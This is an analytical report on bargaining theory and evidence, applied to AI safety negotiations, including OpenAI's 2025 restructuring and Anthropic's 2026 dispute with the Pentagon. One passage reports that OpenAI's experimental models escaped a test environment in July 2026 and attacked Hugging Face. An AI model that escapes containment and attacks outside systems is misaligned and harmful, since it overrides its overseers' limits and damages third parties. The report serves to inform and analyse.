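Fearon's historical evidence comes mostly from the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors in, and the arms talks that took place were not very serious. Khrushchev thought inspectors would spy, and told an American diplomat, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." AI developers may similarly worry that outside evaluators could learn their trade secrets. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could easily monitor from abroad. Satellites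 later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles, and the main dispute became which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

Fearon thinks hard bargaining was an even bigger obstacle to agreement than monitoring in the 1950s. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so he saw a reason to wait for better terms. These cases fit Fearon's theory, but he chose them to illustrate it, and they do not show how often patience causes delay. He also warns that studies of serious negotiations will tend to understate the problem of cheating, because parties seldom bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse.

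If enforcement is the obstacle, the parties will probably spend their time on how to detect cheating, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. A long fight over exact terms suggests they expect the deal to hold. Vague pledges by AI developers are consistent with an enforcement problem, although companies may also sign them for publicity. Schelling suggests breaking a large promise into small steps, so neither side ever has much to lose by trusting the other. For example, two developers could agree to slow down for one month at a time and renew the pact only if both had kept it.

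### When one side expects to grow stronger

Even a party that means to keep its word may be unable to make a convincing promise if it expects to become much stronger. Powell considers two states that divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per year. Either can start a war, which would permanently destroy part of the benefits and give the winner the rest. If war would destroy 10 percent and the state that is stronger today has a 60 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 per year to that state.

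Next year the stronger state's chance of winning will fall to 40 percent. The rising state could then get 0.54 per year by fighting, so it will leave its rival no more than 0.46. The most it can credibly offer today is all of this year's benefits and 0.46 in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, this offer is worth 5.14 in total, while war is worth 5.4. The stronger state attacks, even though the two states together would get 10 from peace and only 9 from war. If the rising state could bind itself to give slightly more in later years, both would be better off.

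Under Powell's general condition, talks must fail if one side's power grows in a single round by more than the whole bargaining surplus. For example, very patient states that would lose 10 percent in a war fail to agree if the balance of power shifts by more than about 11 percentage points at once. If it instead shifts by 5 points a year for four years, the rising state can compensate its rival along the way.

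A developer could be in a similar position if its next model will make a government dependent on the company. The developer might promise to accept strict tests for years, but the government would expect it to demand easier terms once switching suppliers became too difficult. The government might therefore impose a harsh rule now or choose a less capable supplier. Courts reduce this risk when they can enforce a long contract, but they help less with promises between rival developers or promises by a government that can change the law.

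Concessions can also shift power. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes it easier to defeat later. If its power falls gradually, the state can avoid war by making a series of small concessions. But it may fight rather than give up territory that would sharply reduce its power, such as a mountain pass. By analogy, a developer might gradually extend an auditor's access but refuse to hand over a complete copy of its model, which it could never take back.

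If talks stall because the parties hide their urgency, agreement should become more likely as they learn about each other, but if the problem is a future shift in power, better information can make failure more likely. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. In AI talks, signs of a problem with shifting power might include a party rejecting generous promises about the future, asking for something irreversible now, and becoming more anxious to settle as the other side's next model approaches.

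## Does patience pay in experiments and in recorded bargaining?

The alternating-offer model predicts that the party that loses less by waiting gets the better deal. Economists have looked for this advantage in lab experiments since the 1980s and, more recently, in records of real negotiations. Several have found it, but it is usually small, and people split things equally far more often than the model predicts.

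### Early tests with shrinking sums

Most laboratory researchers shrink the sum being divided after each refusal, so that delay costs the players money. They can make one player less patient by shrinking the sum faster for that player than for the other. Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth used this method in 1989 in games of two or three rounds. Neither the players' discount factors nor the number of rounds affected opening offers as theory predicted.

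Economists later repeated part of the experiment with students in Oslo and Copenhagen. They also ran a second version in which the sum stayed the same but each refusal postponed the payment by a week or a month. To work out what theory predicted for this version, they estimated the students' discount factors from choices between earlier and later payments. In all, 300 students played ten games each. Offers are percentages of the sum:

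| Cost of a refusal | Rounds | Responder's discount factor | Predicted opening offer | Average opening offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sum | 3 | 0.40 | 16 | 43.4 |
| Smaller sum | 2 | 0.40 | 40 | 42.3 |
| Smaller sum | 2 | 0.60 | 60 | 45.4 |
| Later payment | 3 | 0.84 | 11 | 44.5 |
| Later payment | 2 | 0.84 | 84 | 46.4 |
| Later payment | 2 | 0.87 | 87 | 49.5 |

The number of rounds should matter a great deal in such short games because it determines who makes the last offer. In the version with later payments, theory predicted that a third round would cut the opening offer from 84 percent to 11 percent, but the offer fell only from 46.4 to 44.5, a difference that could easily be chance. A more patient responder received about 3 points more in both versions, though only two of four statistical tests in each version found the difference significant. Theory predicted a gain of 20 points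 with shrinking sums and about 3 with later payments, so it was right about the size of the effect with later payments, even though the offers were far lower than it predicted.

The same economists also ran an online version with a real week between rounds. The number of rounds again made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because so many participants dropped out.

In 2001, Paola Manzini tested how real waiting affects bargaining. She first measured how much each participant discounted later payments, then had them play a two-round game. A deal in the first round paid out the next day, and a deal in the second round paid out a month later. Proposers learned their opponent's discount factor before making an offer, but their offers were basically unrelated to it. Manzini concluded that bargaining had completely distracted people from thinking about time.

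### When one side waits longer for its money

Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, suspected that measured discount factors were too unreliable for this purpose. They gave randomly chosen players less to lose from delay instead of looking for patient people. At the University of California, Irvine, 348 students bargained in pairs over $50, taking turns to propose. In the main version, each refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. All the bargaining took place in one session, so the students waited only for their money. Each refusal also carried a 25 percent chance that the game would end with both players getting nothing. Each student played ten games against changing opponents and received the money from one of them.

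About half of the opening proposals were equal splits, but weekly players demanded an average of 54.1 percent of the money when they proposed first, compared with 52.1 percent for monthly players. The gap widened with experience, to 54.7 versus 51.5 percent in the last five games. The difference was highly statistically significant but amounted to less than $2 out of $50.

The 25 percent risk probably made the effect much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that a student values money 1 percent less if it comes a week later and 4 percent less if it comes a month later. Without the risk, the model predicts that a weekly player will claim about 80 percent when proposing first, and a monthly player about 20 percent when proposing first. With the risk, which weakens the advantage of patience as it did in the testing example, the predictions are about 60 and 55 percent. The observed gap of 2 or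 3 points is smaller than the predicted 5, but not drastically so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that patience helps, but it doesn't show how much patience would help in talks that are unlikely to collapse.

Close to 75 percent of opening offers led to immediate agreement, and about 90 percent of pairs agreed before the game ended. The theory predicts that every pair will agree immediately. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to players knowing the payment schedule but not how much their opponent minded waiting.

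Two further versions tested for present bias. In one, both players had to wait an extra week for any payment, even after an immediate deal. The weekly players' advantage then largely disappeared, with both types demanding 53.2 percent on average. In the other, each refusal delayed payment to both players by a week, but only one player had the extra week's wait. With a constant discount factor, both players should demand the same share, but the player with the extra wait demanded more, 53.3 percent against 51.9. The students seem to have expected an opponent who could be paid almost immediately to be in a greater hurry. Similarly, an AI developer might bargain less firmly over a contract that pays on signature than over one that pays next year, although a company with a finance department may not share the students' bias.

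Kim and colleagues, like Manzini, also measured some students' time preferences, and found few significant links between these and how the students bargained. Both experiments suggest that personal patience has little effect when the other side must infer it or is told it as a number. A visible and easily understood difference, such as a week versus a month, has more effect. Similarly, in AI safety talks, a government may be more likely to respond to a developer's published launch date than to an economist's estimate of the developer's discount rate.

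Patience also helped players in Leng's (2023) *A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time*. Players could make offers at any moment, and each player's share lost value continuously at that player's own discount rate. After making an offer, a player had to wait a fixed time before making another or accepting one from the opponent. In theory, a long waiting time helps the player who has it, because an opponent who refuses the offer has to wait longer for an answer to a counteroffer. A lower discount rate or a longer waiting time each raised a player's share, but the two together had a weaker effect. If this applies to governments, an agency that needs a month to approve any new offer might get better terms because it is slow.

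Leng's result is hard to reconcile with the early experiments. It rules out the explanation that patience matters only when people have to wait for their money, since Leng's players only saw their shares shrink. The lack of a fixed number of rounds in Leng's game might partly explain the difference, but patience also had little effect in some earlier experiments with shrinking sums and no fixed last round.

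### What deadlines do

A deadline that applies equally to both sides should hurry them without favouring either. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students acted as department heads dividing a salary budget. They first took a general knowledge quiz and were told that the company had previously given the better performer two-thirds of the budget. They then negotiated by exchanging offers and messages, with a limit of ten minutes, 90 seconds or 45 seconds. If they did not agree in time, both got nothing from the budget.

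When pairs had ten minutes to bargain, only 4 of 89 failed to agree. With 90 seconds, 22 of 70 failed, and with 45 seconds, 38 percent did. The pairs with 90 seconds had time to negotiate and exchanged about five offers on average, but they started as far apart as the pairs with ten minutes and did not concede more. Among pairs that agreed, the better performer got about 60 percent under both limits. Half of the deals under the 90-second limit came in the last five seconds, compared with 31 percent under the ten-minute limit.

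Short deadlines made agreement less likely without changing the average terms. In many earlier psychology experiments, by contrast, time pressure mostly led people to concede more. The Bilkent students may have found it harder to agree because they had two reasonable divisions to argue over. The better performers tended to open by asking for two-thirds, as in the past, while the others tended to ask for half. Each student also bargained only once, so they had no chance to learn how soon they needed to compromise. The experiment did not test a deadline that hurts one side more than the other.

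Professional negotiators also reach deals at the last minute. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, studied contract talks between American companies and unions. Fuchs and Skrzypacz report that 31 percent of the 5,002 negotiations in these data settled on the deadline. Their own model predicts a cluster of agreements at that point.

That date is less final than the end of a laboratory game. Unions and companies often keep talking after a contract expires while employees work on under its old terms, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. The union can also strike, and is more likely to if inflation has eroded the old wage or unemployment has fallen. This fits the idea of a disagreement payoff, since workers have less reason to continue under the old contract once its wage buys less. What happens after a deadline can therefore matter as much as the date. A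 government customer whose contract with an AI developer expires would be under much less pressure if it could keep using the model on the old terms than if it lost access that night.

### Twenty-five million negotiations on eBay

The largest set of bargaining records comes from eBay, where many sellers post a price and invite lower offers. The seller can accept, decline or make a counteroffer. Each side can make up to three offers, which expire after 48 hours. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, analysed about 25 million such exchanges from 2012 and 2013. Their working paper and later publications seem to differ on how often people agree immediately.

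According to the abstract of the version published in 2020, also called *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, one-third of exchanges end in immediate agreement. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, put the figure at about 17 percent after the buyer's first offer. In the working paper's detailed counts, sellers accepted 33 percent of buyers' first offers, and buyers accepted 17 percent of the counteroffers sellers made in response. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, found that buyers accepted 16 percent of these counteroffers in a slightly different sample from the same data. One-third is therefore the right figure for first offers, and the summary seems to give the acceptance rate for counteroffers instead.

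About 45 percent of exchanges ended in a deal, so nearly three-quarters of the deals came on the buyer's first offer. Some of these involved little negotiation, because sellers can have eBay automatically accept any offer above a secret minimum. The posted price could also count as the first offer, in which case immediate agreement means paying that price, as buyers did for about 39 percent of the items that sold. The high failure rate doesn't necessarily count against the theory, since a buyer may value an item less than the seller does. Kim's students, by contrast, always knew that they had $50 to share.

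Patient buyers on eBay seem to get better prices. Backus and colleagues could not observe patience directly, so they looked at which buyers later chose the slowest delivery option. For used goods, these buyers paid less by about 7 percent of the item's usual price, or about 6 percent after adjusting for both sides' bargaining experience. For new goods there was no clear difference, perhaps because buyers and sellers can easily look up the usual price. Choosing slow delivery is an imperfect sign of patience, since people who are careful with money may both haggle harder and refuse to pay for faster delivery. The measure also explained less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in used-goods prices.

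The two sides usually move towards each other gradually. In one common pattern, the seller listed an item at about $120 and the buyer offered about $75. The seller then came down by $13, the buyer went up by $12, and the seller accepted. In exchanges of the same length where the seller finally declined, the seller had come down by only about $6, although the buyer had gone up by $14. Backus and Tadelis call the tendency to match concessions *reciprocal gradualism*, and say that it is notoriously difficult to explain in theory. The basic alternating-offer model has no series of concessions, because the first offer is acceptable.

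People also like to split the difference. About 7 percent of offers were almost exactly halfway between the last two prices. These offers were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than their generosity alone would explain, and they succeeded more often than offers that conceded slightly more. The midpoint is an odd standard of fairness because it depends on what the two sides happened to ask for. If a government opens by asking for 30 days of testing and a developer offers none, the midpoint is 15 days, but if the developer opens at 10, the midpoint is 20. Backus and Tadelis point out that negotiators who expect to split the difference should open with extreme demands. On eBay, however, sellers were less likely to accept low first offers.

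Some sellers appear to reveal that they are eager to sell. Sellers who posted round prices such as $300 received first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers with similar but more precise prices, but they were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Backus and Tadelis think buyers take a round price as a sign that the seller will accept less, and that some sellers choose one because they care more about making a sale. Similarly, a developer that fears having no deal more than a long test might do well to admit that it is in a hurry.

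### Slow replies

Negotiators can also signal patience by taking longer to respond. The effect of this is hard to measure, because people may respond slowly when an item is unusual or they don't much want a deal. Fong and Waisman therefore looked at how long the same person had taken to reply in a previous negotiation with someone else over a different item. They assumed that a person who was slow in both was probably just busy, so the delay would have nothing to do with the second item. They analyzed about 7.5 million counteroffers by sellers and 1.9 million by buyers.

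Sellers on eBay took about five hours on average to make a counteroffer. Doubling that time made the buyer 1.9 percentage points more likely to decline and reduced the chance of a sale by 1.3 points. If the item did sell, the price was only 74 cents higher relative to the buyer's first offer. When buyers took twice as long, sellers became 1.3 points more likely to accept, but Fong and Waisman found no clear effect on the final price or the overall chance of a sale. Slow replies made both sides less likely to continue bargaining, but made buyers more likely to leave and sellers more likely to accept, perhaps because buyers can often find something similar elsewhere.

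The results fit, but do not prove, the theory that people show their strength by waiting. Fong and Waisman could not tell whether a slow reply suggested patience, a low opinion of the deal or something else. A buyer may also just lose interest in the meantime. Laboratory evidence is mixed. In a 2001 experiment by Srivastava, players did not infer from delay what the theory predicts.

Delay seems to have helped buyers in a setting where much more was at stake. Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy studied the ransoms of thousands of captives held in Algiers between 1575 and 1692. They used the distances between the captives' home towns, the ransom teams' bases and the ports from which the teams sailed to separate the effect of delay from other influences. Fong and Waisman report that longer delays led to lower ransoms. But the records include only captives who were eventually freed, so they cannot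 be used to tell how often waiting for a better price meant that nobody was freed.

### How far AI safety talks differ

Students dividing $50 and strangers haggling over used goods have little at stake. The average posted price in the eBay data was $95, and Backus and colleagues excluded items above $1,000. Even within this range, when items were priced under about $50, buyers were more likely to pay the posted price, and sellers were more likely to accept a first offer than to haggle. Backus and colleagues infer that each offer takes a fixed amount of time and trouble, so people bargain harder when the gains are larger. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake can hire lawyers and negotiate for months, and might be less willing to accept an equal split just to finish. The difference in patience could then have a larger effect than it did in the laboratory, though none of these studies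 tested this.

The students also bargained anonymously and changed partners, so they knew their opponents could not hold past games against them. Most eBay buyers are also only occasional visitors. A government and a developer, however, may negotiate over one model after another for years. If the government accepts a short test this year, the developer may ask for the same next year, which gives both sides a reason to be stubborn. But a developer that exploits a government's hurry may find it less cooperative when it next needs a permit. Wage talks are closer to this relationship, since unions and companies meet again whenever a contract expires. The 31 percent figure suggests that knowing each other for a long time does not stop negotiators from leaving agreement until the deadline.

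In the experiments and on eBay, two people could make a deal without anyone else's consent, but AI safety talks can involve several ministries, investors or rival developers. With three parties, theory no longer reliably predicts that the patient party does best, and experiments on pairs of students don't show whether it does.

Finally, the students and eBay users were bargaining only over money, so an equal split was easy to identify. The midpoint is less obvious when the parties are bargaining over a power to halt a release, or over a test that finds most problems in its first week. A developer and a government might also appeal to different precedents, such as the length of the last test and the length of tests in another country. The Bilkent students faced a similar conflict between two-thirds and half, and many ran out of time.

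## What did OpenAI concede on safety to complete its 2025 restructuring?

In 2025 OpenAI was in much the same position as the hurried developer in the testing example. It wanted to change its corporate structure and stood to lose funding if it did not finish by about the end of the year, but it needed the cooperation of officials who had no such deadline. OpenAI's opening proposal and much of the final agreement are public, so outsiders can see how far each side moved.

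### What OpenAI needed, and by when

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a commercial subsidiary, which it controlled and which capped investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

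To restructure, OpenAI needed the consent of Microsoft, its longtime backer, and needed two state attorneys general, who regulate charities, not to object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened her review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, mentioned a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

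The deadline came from the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI together with other investors. Under the terms in SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026, but only $10 billion if it did not. Up to $20 billion therefore depended on meeting the deadline. A news article, *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, puts the amount at risk at $10 billion, which may count only SoftBank's own money, since SoftBank planned to have other investors provide $10 billion of the full investment.

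Missing the deadline would have left OpenAI with less to spend while it looked for other investors, who might have offered worse terms. But OpenAI would also have kept the shares it was selling in return for the money, so it would not have lost the full $20 billion. SoftBank might also have agreed to an extension. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank reported in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) that it paid its last $22.5 billion on December 26.

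The attorneys general had less to lose from delay than OpenAI did. The old structure gave the nonprofit full control of the business, and it stayed in place until they agreed to a new one. They therefore had a high disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets if no deal is reached.

### The safety terms

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum on October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced similar terms the next day. The memorandum requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security (California Department of Justice, 2025). This rule does not cover other decisions in which profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

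The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. The nonprofit also had a year to find a second director with no seat on the company's board.

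Several terms help Bonta monitor the company. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. The nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights. It must also tell him in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Advance notice gives him time to respond, for instance by going to court, but not a veto.

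Much of the committee's power already existed. The Decoder reported in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing authority. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. OpenAI gave up the freedom to quietly remove that power later, so the agreement mainly improved enforcement of the committee's authority.

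### How far each side moved

Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, compared the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The main differences were these:

| | Old structure | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Agreement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
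| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business | Yes | Almost no | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the agreements |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

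OpenAI made large concessions from its proposal, but the attorneys general still accepted a deal that left the nonprofit with much less than it had before. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions by OpenAI and calls the result a substantial improvement on the proposal, but says it is still contrary to the charitable mission. Both judgments can be right because the first compares the deal with the proposal and the second compares it with the mission. A party that opens with an ambitious demand can give up much of it and still gain, although nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI deliberately asked for more than it wanted.

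Supporters tended to stress what the nonprofit had kept. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, welcomed a solution that left a nonprofit in control while giving the company flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote that the talks had led to several changes and that OpenAI was better for them (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025).

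Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain pointed out that other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any year. It also raised concerns about the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which depends on the share price rising at least tenfold within 15 years. A nonprofit that gains from fast growth may be less willing to halt a release, so this financial concession could weaken the safety terms.

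Directors must now consider only the mission in safety decisions, so its wording also matters. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so a change to a tax form should not alter the directors' duty.

### What Microsoft got

OpenAI's hurry could strengthen the bargaining position of anyone whose consent it needed, including Microsoft, which had no duty to protect the public. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the power to declare AGI was worth a great deal of money. Willison (2026) traces this provision from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able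 to earn early investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in all.

Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

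The expert panel served mainly to protect Microsoft from an AGI declaration that would cost it money, not to improve safety. Microsoft's longer rights may even have reduced safety. Not For Private Gain notes that under the old terms OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity.

The panel lost most of its purpose in April 2026, when the two companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

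### Did urgency produce the concessions?

OpenAI made its biggest concession, leaving the nonprofit in control, on May 5, 2025, five weeks after the SoftBank agreement and nearly eight months before the deadline. The early date is consistent with urgency as an explanation, since a hurried party in the alternating-offer model concedes at the start. Outside pressure may also explain the concession. Critics had published an open letter in April, and the Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

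A smaller change came closer to the deadline. In September, OpenAI promised that the mission would always guide safety decisions. By late October, the directors could consider only the mission when making those decisions. The change is consistent with growing time pressure, although lawyers often tighten a deal's wording before signing.

The attorneys general's legal power may explain OpenAI's concessions better than urgency does. If Jennings and Bonta could have blocked the plan in court, they could have won concessions even from a developer under no time pressure. California law makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The reach of these powers was open to argument. In a May letter to Bonta defending its plan, OpenAI (2025)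 listed the scope of his office's authority among the legal questions its critics had raised.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. A lawsuit that lasted into 2026 could have cost OpenAI part of its funding even if OpenAI eventually won, so the SoftBank deadline made the threat of a lawsuit more effective. Without that threat, the deadline would have given the attorneys general little leverage.

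OpenAI may have wanted some of the terms anyway. It had created the safety committee before the deal. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Elon Musk. The nonprofit's right to appoint directors could therefore have suited OpenAI's managers as well as the attorneys general. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, which Asianet Newsable, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, lists among the assurances that helped to win approval. That promise had nothing to do with safety and may also have been easy for OpenAI to make.

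Public pressure was strong throughout the talks. Former employees and advocacy groups campaigned against the plan, and a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bonta discussed that case with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during his review, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The memorandum commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers. Such pressure could push a company to concede, and it could also make elected officials afraid to accept a weak deal.

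The case therefore fits the prediction that the more urgent side concedes more, but measuring the deadline's effect would require knowing what OpenAI would have signed without it. The Microsoft terms are slightly better evidence of that effect, because Microsoft won valuable concessions despite having no authority over charities and no voters to satisfy. But Microsoft also held contractual rights that OpenAI wanted to change, and it would presumably have asked for something in return even without a deadline.

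### How the terms have worked since

The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

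A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. After the AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee's power to halt releases was of little use because the models had not been released. Its wider duty to oversee development did apply, but outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later slowed some of its training, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

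Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The contract meant to give the committee its approval rights was still secret. OpenAI's main safety policy, last updated in April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

OpenAI met the requirement for a second independent director in September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. He also joined the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, since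 nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still served on both boards.

In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about the danger. The defendants include the nonprofit as well as the company. The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which Bonta could have used even if OpenAI had not signed the memorandum.

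## Why did a deadline not move Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon?

In 2025 an investor set OpenAI a deadline, and OpenAI gave up a good deal before that date. In February 2026 a customer, the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War), gave Anthropic an ultimatum to drop two safety commitments. Anthropic had only three days to answer and faced a heavier penalty than OpenAI had, but it refused to sign.

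Anthropic later sued, so many of the two sides' emails are now public. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set out the undisputed facts. Accounts of the last two days before the deadline are much less certain because they come mostly from anonymous sources and the two sides themselves.

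### The offers

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

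That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Michael says Anthropic suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. According to Lin, the emails stayed polite, although The Next Web (2026) reports that the talks first soured in January. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

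What Hegseth told Amodei when they met on February 24 is undisputed. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

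The Pentagon sent its "best and final" offer the next night, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Neither side has published the text. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the offer made almost no progress on either limit and that its legal wording would let the Pentagon ignore both at will. Amodei publicly refused the offer on February 26, but said Anthropic would keep supplying Claude, with the two limits, until the Pentagon had moved to another provider.

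Accounts of the final day rely on anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* relays a report in the Atlantic that Hegseth's team was ready to give way on phrases such as "as appropriate", which had left loopholes in earlier drafts. The remaining dispute was over data that companies collect and sell about Americans, including location records, browsing histories and credit card transactions. People briefed on the talks said that Anthropic would let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but wanted a binding promise about commercial data. In a leaked memo to his staff, which The Decoder also covered, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data".

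More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

The talks continued anyway. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) described recent conversations as productive. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael then announced there was no active negotiation. Both statements could be true if the talks broke down after the email, but neither man has explained why they did.

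### The argument over lawful use

The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. In its view, a company should not be able to forbid something by contract if Congress has not forbidden it, because elected leaders and their appointees, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote that no company would dictate the terms of operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*). He added that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

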